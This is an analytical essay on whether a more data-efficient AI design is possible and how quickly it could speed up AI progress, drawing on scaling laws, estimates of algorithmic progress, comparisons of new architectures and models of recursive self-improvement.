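If a fraction q of a model's weights stores particulars, such as facts and idioms, then replacing the heuristics in the rest with more efficient procedures can make the model at most 1/q times smaller. If q is a half, the model could at most halve in size. If q is a tenth, shrinking the rest a hundredfold would make the whole model about nine times smaller. Nobody has measured q for a frontier model. Developers could also move many facts into a database for the model to consult, although that would work less well for the idioms and conventions it needs in every sentence.

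Human expertise also depends heavily on knowledge of particular cases. Chess players spend thousands of hours studying openings, endgames and typical patterns, until they see at a glance a threat that a beginner has to work out. Gwern notes that calculating prodigies seem to combine explicit methods with trained intuition and a huge stock of memorised results.

People may therefore learn from little data because they need fewer examples for each heuristic, not because they learn general algorithms. If so, a much more efficient learner could also end up with a bag of heuristics, and finding one inside a model would be weak evidence of how efficiently the model had learned.

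### Compact storage and efficient learning

In a comment on Numendil's post, zoop distinguished storing what a model has learned efficiently from learning it efficiently. A model that stores its knowledge more compactly may still need as much data to train. Most of the usual evidence that current models are wasteful is about storage.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to a trained network. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Gwern says developers can shrink a model like GPT-3 by orders of magnitude, and small models can match large ones if they train for long enough, though this takes more compute than training a larger model.

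These results show that trained weights contain a lot of redundancy, but not that the model could have learned the same things from less data. A pruned model keeps what the full model learned from its whole training set, and a distilled model learns from a teacher that was already trained on one. A small new model that matches a large old one has similar abilities in fewer weights, but it doesn't necessarily learn more efficiently, because it may have trained on more text, better text or a stronger model's answers.

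The lottery ticket hypothesis comes closer to connecting the two. According to the hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task about as well if trained alone from the same starting weights. But the standard way to find the subnetwork is to train the large network first, and the subnetwork still needs training data.

The Clock is a short procedure, but the small network that learned it went through its training sums about 10,000 times before it generalised. The human brain appears to learn more efficiently but store what it learns less compactly. Gwern cites a very loose estimate that it has the equivalent of 100 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The most data-efficient learner we know of may therefore also be the largest, so a design that needs less data might need more weights.

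### How much less data people need

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of 18. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a rough figure for age 13. Alibaba's Qwen 3, an open model from 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Patel puts frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions.

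The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a person's data. The table treats a word as one token and a token as two bytes:

| What counts | Person | Qwen 3 | Model ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 13 | 100 million | 36 trillion | 360,000 |
| Words by age 18 | 200 million | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Words and condensed sensory input by age 18 | about 100 billion tokens | 36 trillion | 360 |
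| Raw signal from one eye by age 12 | 250 terabytes | 72 terabytes | 0.3 |

The third row uses a round number within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The last row is based on an assumed 10 million bits per second through the optic nerve for 200 million waking seconds.

By the last measure, a child has more data than the model. But the raw signal is a poor measure because it is so repetitive. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour sees nearly the same scene the whole time. Patel and Gwern also point out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so large amounts of visual or auditory data can't be what makes people intelligent. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but a blind child still learns from touch, sound and movement, so a person's data includes more than words. The gap is probably a factor of somewhere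 between hundreds and hundreds of thousands.

A second objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small, at about 3 gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome's 3 billion base pairs need only two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total, which strengthens his point. The genome can't hold anything like a trained model's weights, but it could hold a learning rule, a wiring plan and a set of drives, and good built-in assumptions of this kind may greatly reduce the data needed for learning. However, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them, so a design can be very hard to discover even if its description is short.

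People also reuse what they learned earlier. Players finish a simple platform game in under two minutes, but take more than twenty when its ladders, keys and monsters are disguised as meaningless shapes. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already has 16 years of experience with moving objects. Language models also benefit from earlier training, and can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example in the prompt. Gwern lists several comparisons in which neural networks learn about as well as people from similarly small amounts of data.

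Patel argues that the gap persists after pretraining, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A pretrained model may not need them either if the manual is in its prompt, but it needs far more than the manual when developers train the skill into its weights. Another commenter on Numendil's post made the same distinction between slow learning by gradient descent and fast learning within a prompt, and suggested looking for a way to go straight to the fast kind. That would work only if learning within a prompt extends to tasks unlike those in the training data.

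Breadth also accounts for some of the difference. A frontier model has more knowledge of more subjects than anyone alive, and no learner could acquire that knowledge from 200 million words, because English Wikipedia alone contains billions. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to match one person. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because nobody has trained even a model with narrow knowledge to adult language competence on 200 million words.

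### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain its efficiency. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to the results of many training runs:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If developers divide a fixed compute budget between N and D in the best way, the term for weights is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no term for weights. The term for data could then grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returned to its old value, so the data could shrink by a factor of

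1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. The limit is higher for many models in use, because developers often train small models on far more data than the formula recommends to make them cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, such as the smallest Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives about 55. That is still far below the gap in words, but it would account for much of a gap of 360. The formula also describes one way of training, with little repetition of the data, and doesn't show how a huge model would learn under a different one.

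### Architecture or training method

The third premise requires a design that would find general procedures through training. Transformers can contain such procedures. Tzamos (2026) and colleagues at the company Percepta report building a transformer that can execute arbitrary C programs through its own weights, reliably and for millions of steps. If the company's account of its own work is accurate, the architecture can hold a very general procedure, but the builders put it there, and training might never find it.

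The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) that the limit comes from the architecture, because human language relies on formats of computation richer than a linear sequence and transformers support linear formats at best. If he is right, better training alone would not make a transformer process language as humans do. The transformer might still give the right answers in practice, especially if it writes out its steps.

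Gwern gives several reasons to doubt that the brain owes its efficiency to a special architecture. Different kinds of neural network improve with scale at similar rates. Learning rules modelled on biology have so far done no better than backpropagation, the method that calculates how each weight should change. The human brain also looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, with no obvious new mechanism.

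The training method plausibly explains why models learn local rules. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which should reduce the error on the current examples. A rule that identifies sums ending in 5 reduces the error immediately, while half of a procedure for carrying may not reduce it at all. This would be true in any architecture. It would also explain why models that track reshuffled objects can learn different methods depending only on the order of their training examples.

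Architecture still makes a difference, as the recurrent network on the light-switch task and the recursive models on long calculations showed. But in both cases the researchers had chosen a structure that suited the task, and hand-built structure of this kind has often lost to general methods with more compute. In Go, for example, programs that learned by playing against themselves overtook those built on human knowledge of the game. Gwern suggests that plain multi-layer perceptrons might replace even transformers if developers could stop the perceptrons from overfitting.

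### Training huge networks on little text

Gwern proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. The text would be as varied as possible and free of repetition, so memorising it would help little. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would rise and fall in cycles. Large steps would push the network out of a solution based on memorisation, and smaller steps would let it settle into a better one. Gwern calls this catapulting and sees grokking as a small-scale example. Developers could then prune the network and teach the smaller version whatever facts it lacked.

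A network trained this way would look like a failure until late in training, which might explain why nobody has tried it at scale. Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems for a current model and compare training schedules by how quickly errors on them fall as models grow. They would then inspect the best model to see whether it had learned a general algorithm. A positive result would be the first direct support for the argument from heuristics, because it would show that the same kind of network can learn a general algorithm that ordinary training had not produced.

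Evidence on grokking gives a reason for doubt, because Varma and colleagues found that training favors the general solution only above a critical amount of data. A small and highly varied corpus has few examples of each skill, so many skills might fall below that threshold, and extra weights would not obviously help.

### Less data and less compute are different claims

Even if catapulting worked, it might save no compute. Training a network takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. Training one on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations if every token used every weight. A network with 100 trillion weights would need 8 × 10²² operations for one pass through 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. It would match the frontier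 model's compute after about 11,500 passes, close to the number that the small network needed to learn the Clock. A design could therefore need 230,000 times less text but just as much compute. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would make the comparison even less favourable to catapulting.

Byrnes also expects large savings in compute. He guesses that a system with human-level intelligence and speed could learn from scratch on something like one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that language models were using in 2022. PaLM, Google's largest language model of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a gaming GPU would do a thousandth of that in about ten months.

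He says this guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post. The guess implies a very compact system. A GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold 64 billion weights at four bits each, or one for about every 1,500 synapses in the brain. One critic in the comments thinks the brain's learning algorithm is much more complex than a language model's. Another argues that because evolution works through small improvements, the algorithm must combine many innovations that were each useful on their own, though one of them might still account for most of the benefit.

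Byrnes and Gwern both reason from the brain, but the networks they have in mind could differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand. The brain's existence is good evidence that a learner can reach broad competence from far less data than current models use. It is much weaker evidence about how many weights or how much compute such a learner would need in a computer, or how hard the design would be to find.

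The remaining argument for a much more efficient design is therefore about data, and it doesn't depend on heuristics. It would still hold if researchers found general algorithms throughout today's models, because those models would have needed just as much text to learn them. Heuristics add to the argument in the case of skills such as arithmetic, where a short procedure exists and the model hasn't learned it, because a better learner could use fewer weights as well as less data. For facts and conventions, a better learner could need fewer repetitions than present models do, but it would still have to encounter each one at least once.

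## How quickly could a more efficient design produce much more capable systems?

AI training already gets more efficient every year, so the effect of a new design depends on how its gain compares with the usual pace. That pace is hard to measure because researchers disagree about which models, which kind of performance and which compute to count.

### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed models released from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year (interval 1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually round to 3x. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

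Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they estimated k within three families of Llama models, because the models in each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, and the estimates ran from 1x, which means no gain, to 50x. The lower k is, the more of the observed progress this method attributes to algorithms.

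MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16x to 60x per year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. This measures how quickly developers can match existing capabilities with less compute, which may be much easier than advancing the frontier. For example, the total for a small model distilled from a large one excludes the compute used to train the large model. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. The MIRI analysis forecasts catch-up progress of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% confidence interval of 2x to 200x.

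Estimates of algorithmic progress that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates of 3x to 4x a year, two of which concern the cost of training a model and one the cost of running it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" a misleading name for it.

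In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains would total 44x if they multiplied, but the measured gain from the newest data and recipe together was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Patel and Han still found the two kinds of gain to be mostly independent, because separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The two results are compatible because effects that add up in benchmark scores don't have to multiply as savings in compute.

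Their yearly figure is well below 3x, and they give several reasons. Many improvements made large training runs possible by preventing crashes or saving memory, so they would hardly show up in small runs. Better data may also matter less to large models, which have room to store useful text along with a lot of rubbish.

### How much came from transformers

The estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind it. They trained small models with and without improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than 2x. Together they gave 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

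They found much larger gains when they looked at how performance changed with scale. Before transformers, language researchers mostly used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. In each case, the loss above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute, C, but it fell faster for transformers. If the loss is proportional to C^−a for transformers and C^−b for LSTMs, the transformer's advantage grows as

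gain ∝ C^(1 − b/a).

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extrapolating the curves gives the transformer an advantage of about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels.

The other big change, known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, corrected the rule that developers used to divide compute between more weights and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was worth 3.7x by 2023. The remaining improvements they counted were worth 2.6x, which brings the total to about 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 in the 22,000x could come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small inventions that they did not test.

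These figures require a long extrapolation, because the largest model the researchers trained had only 29 million weights. They also note that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as thoroughly as transformers. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale when the researchers made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller.

If they are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions was one invention whose benefit grew as developers bought more compute. As compute grows, a modern transformer's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at 2x. The record from 2012 to 2023 therefore contains only one change of architecture as large as a sudden jump would require.

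### What a hundredfold gain would be worth

Training compute has grown by 4x to 5x a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x. A new design that suddenly made training 100 times more efficient would then be worth

ln(100) / ln(15) ≈ 1.7 years

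of ordinary progress. The faster ordinary progress is, the less time the same jump saves:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Value of a 100x jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x a year | 1.7 years |
| 6x | 30x a year | 1.4 years |
| 16x | 80x a year | 1.1 years |
| 60x | 300x a year | 0.8 years |

The last two rows use the estimates of catch-up progress, so they probably overstate the usual pace at the frontier. If compute stopped growing and efficiency continued to improve 3x a year, the jump would equal 4.2 years of progress.

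On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a 100x efficiency gain adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so a developer that applied the new design to its largest training run could advance by about three quarters of that distance in one release. This would be a dramatic change, though similar in size to the advantage transformers had over LSTMs at 2017 compute levels.

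The calculation assumes that the gain arrives all at once, applies to everything the model learns and is the same at any scale. It also assumes that earlier improvements carry over to the new design. Some might not, because many are adjustments to transformers, and even improvements to the same architecture can combine to give less than the product of their separate gains. The calculation covers only compute, so a design that needed much less data but the same amount of compute would show no gain, although it might learn skills for which few examples exist.

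The result changes most if the gain depends on scale. From the 63% a year and the growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume, 4.1x a year, the advantage over LSTMs multiplies by about 2.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new design has a 100x advantage over a transformer trained with 10²⁷ operations, roughly the scale of today's largest runs, and that this advantage shrinks at the same rate in smaller runs:

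| Compute used by the transformer | Advantage of the new design | Value at 15x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 100x | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 20x | 1.1 years |
| 10²³ operations | 4x | 6 months |
| 10²¹ operations | 0.8x | None |

In the smallest run, the new design is worse than the one it would replace. A team that tested it only at that scale would probably abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues also point out this risk. Developers with the most compute would benefit most, and they would discover the advantage gradually as they tried larger runs.

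### Puzzle solvers, looped models and hybrids

Several recent designs have looked much more efficient than standard transformers, so it matters whether their advantages hold in controlled comparisons and at larger scales.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released by Sapient Intelligence in 2025, has only 27 million weights. It combines a module that updates quickly with one that updates slowly, and refines its answer over several rounds. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples for each type of puzzle, without any ordinary text. They reported that it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some far larger language models at the time.

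The ARC Prize Foundation then tested the system on puzzles that its developers had not seen, where it scored 32%, and examined which parts of it mattered. A standard transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the full model, so the two-speed structure contributed little, and repeatedly refining answers contributed much more. The model also had to train on the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. When it trained on those examples alone, its score on the public test fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting the particular puzzles in the test rather than from a general skill learned on other puzzles.

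Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung removed most of the hierarchy in her Tiny Recursive Model, which applies one two-layer network of about 7 million weights repeatedly. She reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved 87% of a set of very hard sudokus, of which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55%. Adding layers made the results worse, because the network overfitted its small training set. These results are good evidence that repetition can replace size on puzzles with fixed rules. But neither model learned language, and frontier language models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1.

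Looped transformers apply the same idea to text by running their layers several times for each token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their layers, the models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. The advantage therefore extended well beyond puzzles, but it was mainly a saving in weights, because running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10 billion once.

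Zhu and colleagues also found that looping made a model better at combining facts but did not increase the number of facts it could store. One would expect this if a better design can compress procedures but not individual facts.

Hybrid models replace most of a transformer's attention layers with state-space layers. Attention looks back at every earlier token, while a state-space layer updates a fixed-size summary with each token. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA compared models with 8 billion weights trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Models without any attention were worse at copying from the prompt and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 standard tasks, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to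 eight times faster. The hybrid would therefore be much cheaper to run, but it learned only slightly more from the same training data.

None of these comparisons shows a hundredfold gain in the compute needed to train a general language model. The two puzzle solvers had the most striking results but were tested on the narrowest range of tasks. The looped and hybrid models showed smaller gains on broader tests.

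### Whether AI research already sustains itself

AI systems that help with AI research might also find a better design. Better models could speed up the search for better algorithms, which would in turn produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop becomes strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if developers stop adding staff and compute.

In their model, this happens if

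return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so this term is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute increases by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

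To see how close developers are, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

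or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate the benefit, so the true figure is likely to be lower still. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but has been getting stronger.

Like the 100x example, this conclusion depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is uncertain. If efficiency grows 6x a year instead of 3x and research effort still triples, the return to research rises to ln(6)/ln(3), or 1.6, and the threshold falls to about 9% per point. At 10x a year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as Epoch AI's estimate for training as a whole, the threshold is 7%. The reported productivity gain would then be enough.

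Another assumption may make the threshold too low. The slope of 6.5 comes from a comparison across models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Some of the benefit credited to compute may therefore come from algorithms, which is why Ho and colleagues compared models within families. With a slope of 4, the threshold would be 25%. The calculation gives researchers something useful to measure, but it can't yet rule out either answer.

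*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar test. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, that measures whether an improvement leads to larger or smaller improvements in later generations of AI. Progress can be rapid while this number is below one, for example because developers keep buying more chips, and the number can exceed one before anyone notices an acceleration.

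Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two parts that each use one unit of compute, and AI systems learn to do one of them with 100 times less. Total compute falls only from 2 units to 1.01, a gain of just under 2x, because the other part still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. AI may also improve mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and remain poor at inventing new architectures. But they note that such a system could happen to find a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning while in use. A narrow acceleration in research would then produce the broad jump in capability that proponents of a better design expect.

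Two of the paper's authors discuss these obstacles in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. They don't find the evidence for any single obstacle overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Small teams and large experiments

Byrnes expects a much more sudden change than in any of these models. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, between zero and 30 person-years of further research would be enough to reach superintelligence. He also expects this AI to need little compute, so a small team could do the work with existing chips.

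Byrnes's guess about compute comes to about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, 360,000 times less than Patel's figures imply for a current frontier model. At 15x a year, an efficiency gain of that size is worth 4.7 years of progress. Byrnes has in mind a system more capable than today's models, so the gain would be even larger. If he is right, the 100x example greatly understates the jump.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, gives some support to the idea that a few people can find large gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR estimates that each 1% took roughly 16 hours of work. If that rate held throughout, the whole speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or around three years of full-time work for one person. But the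 contributors optimised one small model for one target, and such gains may shrink or disappear in a larger model. The speed-up also came from many small steps rather than a single breakthrough.

The case for slower change starts from the need for large experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training. If the best designs show their advantage only at large scale, a small team can't identify them cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

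capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute.

They also suggest that existing methods may work best at large scale because developers expected ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it. The transformer's growing advantage is therefore only weak evidence that no design could be far better at small scale. It does show that such a design would differ from the most important improvement so far.

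Forethought, a research organisation, considers fast change a serious possibility even without a new paradigm. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how AI systems could take over AI research and speed up progress by improving software, without waiting for new hardware. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow the acceleration but not stop it. A design that learns from fewer examples would weaken the objection further.

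Gradual adoption would also spread the effect over time. Developers can mix a new component with existing ones, as they do in hybrids, and increase its share as they learn to use it. They have to rebuild software, repeat experiments at several scales and complete a long training run before anyone can use the result. These delays matter a lot for a 100x gain that saves 1.7 years, because a year of testing and adoption would take up more than half of that time. They matter much less for the gain Byrnes expects, because a design that can learn from scratch on one gaming GPU would not need a frontier developer's data centre.

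### What each side would expect to see first

If Byrnes is right, the first sign may be a modest result from an unfamiliar line of research. A small system would learn several unrelated kinds of task from little data and, unlike the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, would not train on the test's own examples. Its advantage would hold or grow when other teams repeated the comparison with ten and then a hundred times as much compute. Within months, developers that had not increased their compute would make large gains in capability.

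People who expect slower change would look for a new component that performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, then makes up more of each generation of large models. They would also expect the biggest developers to gain the most and capability to keep following training compute closely.

If AI systems drive the acceleration, research productivity should rise by more with each new model, and efficiency gains should keep speeding up even when staff and compute stay the same. Developers could measure this, but they have published almost nothing about how much of their research budget goes to running AI models.

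Outside observers would have to rely mostly on benchmarks. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but they also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. In real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models.
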